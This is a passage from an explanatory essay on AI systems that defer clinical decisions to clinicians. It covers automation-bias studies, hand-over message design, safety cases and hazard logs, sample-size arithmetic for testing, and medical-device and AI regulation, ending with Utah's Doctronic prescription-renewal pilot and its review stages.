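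An online survey of about 20 minutes is a limited test of a hospital decision. The participants couldn't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and they knew that nobody would come to harm. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase. Both randomised groups saw those cases first, and they later missed almost the same share of necessary treatments (41% and 42%).

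The result is also weaker for diagnosis, the main outcome the researchers registered in advance. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with wrong predictions and 62% with deferral. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with deferral, but the increase could be due to chance. Tang and Chen therefore slightly overstate the finding when they cite the study as evidence that clinicians miss more diagnoses as well as more treatments after the AI defers.

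A fair assessment of deferral should also count the predictions that the software did show. On these, which were mostly right, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the deferral group. Weighting the two sets by size (28 and 107 predictions) gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. The deferral group did best, although a real system would withhold some good predictions and show some bad ones.

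Azad, Krumholz and Saria (2026) described deferral as a "first-class safety mechanism", a phrase that Jabbour's team quotes and disputes. The overall figures support deferral, but the missed treatments are good reason not to assume that a deferred patient is safe. In acute respiratory failure, leaving a patient untreated may do more harm than giving an unnecessary drug.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) objects to relying on clinicians as a failsafe because this shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In the paper's example, a specialist examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was right. A deferral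 message wouldn't push her towards either answer, but she would still have to make the decision, and she would need enough time and information to do it properly.

### Missed treatments and the threshold

The 5% threshold (a referral at 5 points, a missed illness at 100) assumed that the clinician never misses anything. Using the miss rates from the experiment as *m*, the clinician's chance of missing the illness, gives:

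$$\frac{5}{100 \times (1-0.31)} = 7.2\% \qquad \frac{5}{100 \times (1-0.42)} = 8.6\%$$

These figures are only illustrative, because the experiment measured missed treatments for individual conditions in cases that had misled a model, not seriously ill patients being sent home. But the figures show how much the value of a referral depends on what happens afterwards. With a biased oximeter, the breathless patient's risk is 8.7%. Referring her prevents an average of 3.7 points of harm if the clinician never misses an illness, 1.0 if *m* is 31%, and less than 0.1 if *m* is 42%.

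In the invented clinic, improving poor hand-overs would help more patients than referring fewer of them, which is what the formula suggests if taken literally. With a 5% threshold, the system refers 1,315 of 10,000 patients, 365 of whom are seriously ill. Clinicians would miss 113 of these at the lower miss rate and 153 at the higher one, a difference of 40. A hand-over that restored the lower miss rate would help all 40, but raising the threshold to 8.6% would help none of them, because everyone the system refers already has a risk of at least 16%.

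### Automation bias

Including the model's best guess could improve the hand-over by giving the clinician a starting point, but it risks automation bias, which is strong even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

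| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. But even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

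*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people follow advice more when it is harder to check, and that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer. Both findings matter when symptoms and measurements disagree, because a clinician who has only the patient's message and one oximeter reading can't easily check which is wrong, and a language model can write a persuasive explanation for either.

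Training may not be enough to prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues compared physicians who received error-free advice with those who received advice containing errors. All the physicians had AI training and could choose whether to use the advice. Tang and Chen cite the trial as evidence that wrong output lowers physicians' accuracy even after such training.

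AI guidance can still be useful in some deferred cases. In the X-ray data that Sun and colleagues used, radiologists with guidance outperformed those without it by the largest margin on fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and fractures. But when a system defers because its evidence conflicts, its conclusion is in doubt. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an alternative in which the human always makes the decision and the system chooses only which information to display. When findings conflict, such a system could show both and hide the predicted diagnosis.

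### What the message should contain

The words "the model defers to you" don't explain why the system deferred or what the clinician should check. For the breathless patient, a more useful message might include:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for deferral | The patient's symptoms and oxygen reading conflict |
| Self-report | Breathless at rest since this morning; typed by the patient at 10:40 |
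| Measurement | Oxygen saturation 96%; home finger oximeter, model named, at 10:52, while sitting |
| Known weakness | This oximeter can read too high on dark skin |
| What could settle it | A reading while walking, an arterial blood sample, a blood count for anaemia |
| What remains open | The system has not ruled out serious illness |
| Deadline | A clinician should contact the patient by 11:30 |

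The source of each finding helps the clinician avoid counting the same evidence twice. The time of each finding shows whether both describe the same moment. The suggested tests give the clinician a way to act on the disagreement, and she may think of better ones.

The line about serious illness addresses the first of Jabbour's two explanations, but it may not be enough. Participants in that study still missed more necessary treatments, even though they had already confirmed that a deferral expressed no opinion and had to rate the likelihood of every condition in every case. A worthwhile test would compare naming the specific danger, such as a clot in the lung, with giving a general warning.

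Some systems already supply part of this information. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a language model that defers uncertain cases with a written guide to the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. It warns that clinicians are overloaded and reluctant to spend time interacting with AI, so a long guide might go unread. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) points out that even basic questions of format remain open, such as whether bullet points work better than a short summary.

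There is some evidence that displaying conflicts helps people find them. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, built an interface for diagnosing rare diseases in which several AI "specialists" debate a case. The patient's data stay on screen, and a badge marks any finding that two specialists have used to support different diagnoses. Clicking on a conflict highlights the disputed evidence and the relevant arguments. Twelve participants with clinical backgrounds tried this interface on one case and a plain transcript of the debate on another, then rated both from 1 to 7:

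| Rating | Conflict display | Plain transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see why conflicts arose and which remained | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Understood how the specialists used evidence | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Confident in the diagnosis | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Mental demand | 3.8 | 5.4 |

The other three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in confidence could easily be chance. The small rise in confidence is arguably a good sign, since seeing a conflict more clearly shouldn't by itself make anyone more certain. Nine participants also said they looked at the highlighted patient data before reading the AI's interpretation, whereas with the transcript they had read the interpretation first. Looking at the data first might reduce automation bias, though these ratings can't show whether it did.

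The study compared the display with a long transcript, which is easy to improve on, and most participants were in their twenties. It also tested conflicts between AI interpretations of the same data. A clinician who can quickly see that two AI specialists read a biopsy differently may still not know whether to trust a patient's description of her breathing over an oximeter reading.

Useful information doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. None of these studies compared a bare deferral with a full hand-over message. A direct test would give clinicians the same contradictory cases with one or the other, then count missed illnesses and time each decision.

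### An unusual mix of patients

Deferral also changes which patients a clinician sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed the rarer condition, a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. This may be good for patients, because a person looks at more of the dangerous cases, but it means the deferred images are very different from the ones a radiologist normally sees.

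Pesenti and colleagues tested whether an uneven mix affects people's judgement by asking 226 participants to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Some participants received a fairly even mix and others mostly one type. Those with the uneven mix were less accurate on the more common type. The researchers suspect that people who give the same answer many times in a row begin to doubt it and change some correct answers.

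Searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, usually produce the opposite error, in which people overlook the target. Classifying galaxy images is very different from diagnosing patients, so it isn't clear which error clinicians would make. But the experiment is further evidence that a clinician's error rate can depend on how the system chooses cases.

In the invented clinic, 5% of all patients are seriously ill, compared with 28% of those the system refers under the 5% threshold. A clinician who doesn't know this might reassure referred patients too readily. The hand-over could include the 28% figure, as long as the clinic updates it whenever the threshold or the patient population changes.

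### Clinicians who share the model's bias

A referral helps less if the clinician makes the same mistake as the system. For example, an oximeter may read too high on dark skin and show a normal value. If the software calculates a low risk from that value, and the doctor looks at the same value and agrees, the second opinion adds very little because both assessments depend on one faulty measurement.

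The threshold formula can make this worse. Suppose clinicians miss 20% of serious illnesses in patients with light skin and 60% in patients with dark skin. The thresholds are then 6.25% and 12.5%, so the system refers fewer of the patients with dark skin, for whom the oximeter and the clinicians are already less reliable. Each referral does prevent less harm in the second group, but the sensible response is to lower the miss rate by adding an arterial blood sample to the referral. A hospital should not let software set a higher threshold for a group just because its doctors miss more illness in that group.

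Past records can also hide a bias that the model and the doctor share. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026), a study of how hospitals allocate donor kidneys, points out that past decisions record what people did, not what they should have done. If a doctor dismissed a patient's breathlessness and nobody followed it up, the record may list the patient as healthy. A model trained on that record would learn the mistake, and an evaluation against the same record would count both the model and the doctor as correct.

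Pollack and colleagues use a separate AI audit to check the rules their system has learned against the medical literature and flag the contentious ones. A similar audit might catch a rule such as "ignore breathlessness when oxygen saturation is normal". It would be less useful for finding a bias that researchers haven't documented, so it is important to follow up some of the patients whom both the system and the clinician reassured.

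### Loss of skill

Clinicians may also get worse at a task that software usually does for them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

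The risk may be greater with deferral. Those doctors still performed every colonoscopy, whereas a clinician in the invented clinic would see 1,315 patients and never meet the other 8,685. She would get plenty of practice with worrying cases but little with the ordinary ones that teach her what normal breathlessness looks like. On the other hand, Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases an AI had deferred than on randomly chosen ones. People who feel more capable aren't necessarily more accurate, but boredom and fatigue can cause mistakes too.

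A clinic could reduce the problem by sending clinicians a random 2% of the patients whom the system would otherwise reassure (about 174 people), without telling them which patients these are. This would take up appointments, but it would give clinicians practice with ordinary cases and might reveal illnesses the system had missed. The 28% figure in the hand-over would then fall to about 25%.

### Referrals that nobody receives or follows

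In a hospital, somebody is usually responsible for a deferred case. A consumer chatbot may just tell the user to see a doctor, and unless a clinician takes over, it has only abstained. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests language models on synthetic cases with incomplete evidence and similarly counts a deferral as no decision rather than a correct one. It warns that inappropriate deferrals could delay care or add to clinicians' workload.

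The best-known evidence on whether people follow such advice comes from telephone lines, usually staffed by nurses. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher found that callers followed 62% of recommendations overall, but that compliance was low when callers were advised to see a general practitioner. People might follow a chatbot's advice more or less often than a nurse's. The trial by Bean and colleagues can't be used to compare them, because its participants were acting out invented cases.

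Missed referrals and missed diagnoses compound. If 62% of seriously ill patients follow a referral and clinicians miss the illness in 31% of those patients, about 43 in 100 get the right treatment. If clinicians miss 42%, the figure falls to 36. These percentages come from very different settings, but the calculation suggests that getting more patients to an appointment can help as much as improving the clinician's decision. If 90% of patients followed the referral, 52 in 100 would get the right treatment even at the higher miss rate.

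A service can make this more likely by booking the appointment itself and sending the hand-over message directly to the clinic. It should count a deferral as complete only when a clinician has accepted the case, and alert someone else if nobody accepts it by the deadline. The Bristol system emails a nurse, which doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the message.

If the patient doesn't attend, the service should contact her again and ask why. She may feel better, she may have nobody to look after her children, or she may have seen 96% on her oximeter and decided the referral was a mistake.

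## The safety case for a deferral threshold

Before a clinic uses the breathless-patient system, it needs good reason to believe that the whole process, from the patient's first message to her appointment, is safe enough. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power give such reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

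### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim that is specific enough to be proved wrong. The invented clinic could claim that, for adults who describe their symptoms by message and send a finger oximeter reading, the system leaves no more serious illness untreated than the nurse phone line it replaces. This claim doesn't cover children or people without an oximeter, so the clinic would need a separate case before offering the system to them.

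The comparison with the phone line is necessary because the system would miss some illnesses even if it worked exactly as designed. Under the rule that refers both high-risk patients and those whose symptoms and measurements disagree, it would reassure 54 of the 500 seriously ill people among 10,000 patients, or 108 if the oximeters were biased. The safety case therefore cannot claim that the system misses fewer than 1% of serious illnesses.

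The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Engineers often list the *hazards*, the ways the system could contribute to harm, and argue that each is under control. Many draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links claims to their evidence and assumptions. If the clinic assumes that patients use one of three tested oximeters and a pharmacy starts selling a fourth, the diagram shows which claims are now in doubt.

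The *hazard log* is the working list behind the argument. For each hazard, it records the causes, the possible harm, the controls and the person responsible. Staff update it after incidents, so it keeps changing after the launch. A short version for the breathless patient might be:

| Hazard | What could happen | Main control | Claim that needs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction missed | The software overlooks her breathlessness and reassures her | A fixed question about breathlessness at rest | The system flags at least 99% of conflicts between symptoms and readings |
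| Wrong source believed | Her oximeter reads too high and outweighs her symptoms | Reliability figures for each device and skin tone | The stated risks match the observed rates of illness in every group |
| Too many cases deferred | She waits behind people with trivial conflicts | A second reading before referral, where delay is safe | Clinicians can keep up in the busiest weeks |
| Deferred case not seen in time | Nobody opens the message about her | A named clinician, a deadline and a second alert | At least 99% of deferred patients reach a clinician before the deadline |

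The clinic should test how often the complete system misses contradictions in patients' real messages. Verily's detector found only 71% of discrepancies when tested as a complete system, so the clinic should also make the task easier. If patients answer yes or no to a question about breathlessness and type their reading into a separate box, a simple rule can compare the two. Some people will still misread the question or type 69 instead of 96. Phoning a sample of patients straight after they answer would show how often this happens.

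To check whether the system relies on the wrong source, the clinic needs to compare each oximeter's readings with arterial blood samples, across skin tones and near the cutoff. It also needs to follow patients up. The system estimates a 4.5% risk of serious illness for breathless patients with a normal reading, so about 45 out of 1,000 should be seriously ill. If the oximeters are biased and the true risk is 8.7%, about 87 would be, which is far too many to be chance. With only 100 patients, the expected numbers would be about 5 and 9, which are too close to tell apart confidently.

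Sometimes a gap in the record misleads the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid losses that hospitals can't record electronically. The software may recommend more fluid even when the clinician can see that the patient already has too much. Testing the software against the same record wouldn't reveal this error.

Deferring too many cases could create a dangerous queue. The clinic needs to know how many deferred patients arrive in the worst week of winter and how long the sickest ones wait, because an annual average could hide a January backlog.

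**A deferred case may not be seen in time.** The software can record when it defers a patient and when a clinician accepts the case. Managers can also send test cases at night to check that somebody responds. TREWS, a warning system for sepsis, provides some evidence that speed matters. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed, but the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Prompt attention isn't enough on its own, because clinicians can still miss treatments after a deferral, as they did in Jabbour's experiment.

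All of this evidence has to come from the same threshold. If a team tests detection at a 4% threshold and waiting times at 8%, it hasn't tested both for any one system it could launch.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose testers give the system *n* emergencies and it misses none. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

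$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No misses among 300 emergencies therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the system misses any cases, the testers need a larger number:

| Misses in the test | Emergencies needed for a limit of 1% | Emergencies needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
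| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The testers should fix the number of test cases in advance. Otherwise they could keep adding cases after a miss and stop as soon as the result looked acceptable.

Some claims are much easier to test than others, because the relevant cases are more common. In the invented clinic, collecting 300 cases of each kind would take:

| Cases that count | Patients needed |
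|---|---|
| Deferred patients | 1,000 |
| Patients with conflicting evidence | 1,100 |
| Seriously ill patients | 6,000 |
| Seriously ill, breathless patients with a normal reading | 37,000 |

A clinic could check its deadlines within weeks, but it might need years to collect enough patients of the last kind by itself. It most needs evidence for those patients, so several clinics would have to pool their results.

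Each patient group also needs its own count. If 30 of the 300 emergencies involve patients with dark skin and the system catches all 300, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1% overall but 9.5% for those patients. A system that misses 8% of their emergencies on average would still have about an 8% chance of catching all 30. If they make up a tenth of the clinic's patients, finding 300 emergencies among them would take about 60,000 patients in total.

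Repeated runs of one case aren't independent tests. The ChatGPT Health study sent each of its emergency scenarios to the service 32 times. This is a good way to measure how consistently the service handles one asthma attack, but it isn't the same as testing 32 patients with asthma. Late reviews aren't independent either, because one understaffed night can delay every case that arrives.

### Silent trials and staged release

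In a *silent trial*, the software processes real patients' information, but neither patients nor staff receive its advice. The clinic later compares the software's decisions with what happened. This can reveal missed contradictions, biased probabilities and excessive referrals without exposing anyone to bad advice. The trial should run through a winter, because respiratory infections change both the mix of illnesses and the length of the queue.

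The clinic also has to follow up patients whom both the nurse and the software would have reassured. It could phone a random sample after a month and check hospital admissions for everyone.

A silent trial can't show whether patients follow the advice or how clinicians respond to a deferral, so the next step is a staged release. In the first stage, a clinician approves every reassurance before the patient receives it. In the second, the system sends its advice immediately and a clinician checks it the same day. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. The safety case should state in advance how many patients each stage needs and which results would allow the next stage to begin.

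### Drift and withdrawal

A system can become less safe without any change to its software. Patients buy different oximeters, a new virus spreads or the clinic takes on an older population. Engineers call this *drift*. The obvious way to monitor it is to track the share of patients the system defers, but for the breathless patient's main danger this hardly works:

| | Accurate oximeters | Biased oximeters |
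|---|---|---|
| Referrals per 1,000 patients | 311 | 305 |
| Seriously ill patients reassured per 10,000 | 54 | 108 |

Biased oximeters double the number of missed illnesses, but referrals fall by only six in a thousand, which is well within ordinary variation. Following up reassured patients is a better way to detect the bias. Among 2,000 of them, the clinic would expect to find about 16 serious illnesses if the oximeters were accurate and 31 if they were biased. Counting alerts can't replace this follow-up, even though it requires many phone calls.

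The clinic should also set the conditions for withdrawal before launch, when nobody has bad results to explain away. For example, it could pause the system if the system reassures a patient despite a red flag, or if more than 1% of deferred patients wait past the deadline in any week. If the language model is replaced, the clinic should return the system to a silent trial, because Verily's detection rate fell when researchers substituted a newer model.

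To withdraw a faulty system, a clinic also needs another way to answer patients. If it has closed its nurse phone line to save money, it may keep the faulty system running.

### The AI Clinician

Researchers at the University of York and Imperial College London have carried out part of this process for a real model, the AI Clinician. It recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. It learned from past treatment records by *reinforcement learning*, in which software looks for the decisions that earn the highest total reward. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The system was a proof of concept and not meant for use on patients.

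The team followed the principles of AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combined reusable safety arguments with a process for producing the evidence during development. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking system, describes six stages and 34 items of evidence. The stages are:

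1. Define what the model does within the larger system.
2. Turn the system's hazards into safety requirements for the model.
3. Collect data that suits those requirements.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on separate data.
6. Test it within the larger system.

The main benefit of a safety case is that each hazard leads to a particular test. For the breathless patient, the hazard "wrong source believed" would become a requirement for accurate probabilities in every skin-tone group. That requirement determines which patients the training and test data must include.

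Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four unsafe decisions with the help of expert clinicians. They first counted how often doctors had made them in a large database of intensive care records:

| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressors, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
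| Maximum vasopressors, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors in every situation except the third, where the difference could be chance. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original model 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. (The doctors' four separate counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions may fall into two categories, but such a round difference could also be a slip.)

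A 12% reduction is modest for a model trained specifically to avoid these decisions. The count also comes from the training data, so it doesn't show how the model would do on new patients. A simple filter could have blocked all 18,929 decisions, but it would also have blocked any that were medically justified.

The hazard definition probably included some reasonable decisions. Otherwise, doctors neglected more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill by other measures, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated it for that reason. A doctor might have seen that a patient looked well despite an alarming reading, but the hazard definition is based on the assumption that the reading was right.

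The right blood pressure target is uncertain. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65, but a single target increasingly looks inappropriate. Festor and colleagues therefore tested a range of cutoffs. They acknowledge that some patients in the data were probably dying and that others, such as those with certain brain haemorrhages, may have needed unusually high blood pressure.

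The study didn't assess whether the safer-looking decisions led to better outcomes, and it left out AMLAS's work on data management and testing in hospitals. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so the team had to adapt it to reinforcement learning. The study is a useful example of turning hazards into tests, but it provides only part of a safety case, and none of its hazards involves deferral.

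### Who checks the argument

Developers usually write the safety case for their own product, so they argue towards the conclusion they want. Some of the AI Clinician's developers also helped choose the four unsafe decisions it had to avoid. This was reasonable for research, but a company selling a product could choose hazards that its system already handles well.

The best-known example of a failed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. One Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the fatal danger, partly because the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

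The usual reply is that someone independent should review the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers a practical way to do this, with templates for *defeaters* (reasons that a claim might be false) and a description of workshops in which outside experts looked for them. A defeater for the breathless-patient system might be that the tests used hospital oximeters, but patients use cheaper ones at home.

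Outside testing can also reveal failures that a developer's own figures don't. Hospitals had widely adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a health records company, before an independent study found that it detected only 33% of cases. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that only 12% of the model's alerts were correct.

An independent reviewer still has to check the safety case thoroughly. Haddon-Cave criticised Nimrod's independent adviser for approving the aircraft's safety case without checking it properly. A clinic's reviewer should be able to rerun the tests on the original data and stop the launch, and shouldn't earn more by approving it.

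### What the rules require

The main rules mostly require somebody to set a limit on how many emergencies a diagnostic system may miss, justify that limit and take responsibility for it, but none of them gives a number.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. The manufacturer has to identify hazards, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, control the others and keep collecting information after the product goes on sale. The standard ranks safer design as the best control, followed by protective measures and then by warnings and training. For the breathless patient, designing the system so that a normal reading can't cancel her symptoms is therefore a stronger control than a message that oximeters can read too high on dark skin.

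In England, the NHS has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. A hospital can't rely on the manufacturer's safety case alone, because hazards such as an unread message depend on its own staff. But the officer may work for the organisation whose system they are approving, so the standards don't fully resolve the objection about independence.

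US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation, and it must not analyse medical images or certain signals. Until January 2026, FDA guidance on this exemption generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. Under the revised guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

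A system that reassures the breathless patient directly wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because its user is a patient. The same software might qualify if it advised a nurse and let her see the symptoms and the reading behind the advice. Showing her the conflict would then help the company legally and help her decide. But the exemption only means that the FDA doesn't regulate the software as a device, and it isn't evidence that the software is safe.

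Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Emergency triage systems count as high-risk, and so does most AI in medical devices that need outside approval. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's existing rules for medical devices apply in the meantime.

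A deferral system could satisfy Article 14 without a clinician approving every decision, if staff can monitor and stop the software. But a doctor who receives 300 alerts a day has little ability to oversee the software, so the evidence on queues and late reviews also helps show whether a system meets the legal duty.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried a version of staged release on real patients. In January 2026 it began a 12-month pilot that lets software from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal laws don't normally allow software to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready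 to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the renewal process. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software compares the photograph with prescription records from the Surescripts network. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

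Several things send the case to a doctor:

- Surescripts shows a more recent prescription, for example with a different dose.
- The software detects conflicting information.
- The case is more complex than a preset safety threshold allows.
- The patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug.
- The patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor.

Conflicting information is therefore an explicit reason to defer, which is rare among the systems described so far. However, the agreement doesn't define a conflict or give a value for the safety threshold. The software also has few measurements that could contradict the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full health record may contain but Surescripts doesn't reliably show, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses. If a patient says she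 feels fine while her kidneys are failing, the software may have no kidney test to check her answer against.

The memo nevertheless recommends encouraging patients to share their records, not requiring it, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude the people who most need the service. Pharmacists and online doctors also often renew prescriptions without a full record. Another reason is that the list of drugs supposedly excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the blood tests the memo also proposes for patients on two drugs that were on the list, apixaban (a blood thinner) and chlorthalidone (a blood pressure drug).

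For blood thinners, the memo also proposes fixed questions about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. As with red flags in triage, any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor.

#### The review stages

The agreement has three stages. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review it afterwards. After that, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first stage as 250 prescriptions for each class of medication, which would be a much larger test.)

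The agreement requires benchmarks for measures such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no passing scores. Even a perfect first stage would be limited evidence, because finding no serious errors among 250 patients would still leave an upper limit of about 1.2% on the serious error rate. There would also be little more than one patient per drug on average. If 5% of the requests were unsafe to renew, the stage would include about 12 of them. Catching all 12 would still leave an upper limit of about 22% on the share of unsafe requests that the software misses.

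The monthly checks could also miss rare mistakes. If the software makes ten dangerous renewals in a month, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. Doctors would use their time better by checking more of the renewals for high-risk drugs and fewer of those for vitamins, which are also on the list.

#### The results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. Multiplying these gives the results for every 100 requests:

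| Software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Escalate | 19.3 | 8.7 |

The 8.7 unnecessary escalations fit state officials' description of the software as generally overcautious. But doctors wanted something more before renewal in 25.8 of every 100 cases, and the software escalated only three quarters of those. In the other 6.5, it would have renewed the prescription even though the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. In the second stage, those prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before a doctor saw them.

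Most of the disagreements would probably have done little harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at worst in its own analysis. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the software, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

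The doctors' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they judged each case from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug, the doctor and the software could both make the same mistake. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. This shows that the software's decisions resembled the doctors', but not that the doctors had enough information. The slides also report that an independent evaluation had begun.

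#### Oversight and liability

The state's medical board learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect, and 11 of its 14 members asked in April for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing rejected the request in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable defence of the first stage, but it doesn't justify moving to the second. The state can cancel the pilot at any time and for any reason, but no particular result obliges it to do so.

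It is less clear who would pay if a renewal harmed somebody. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal made by the software. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's memo proposed removing the malpractice clause and the cap for these renewals. Without that change, both the doctor and the company could have denied responsibility for the decision.

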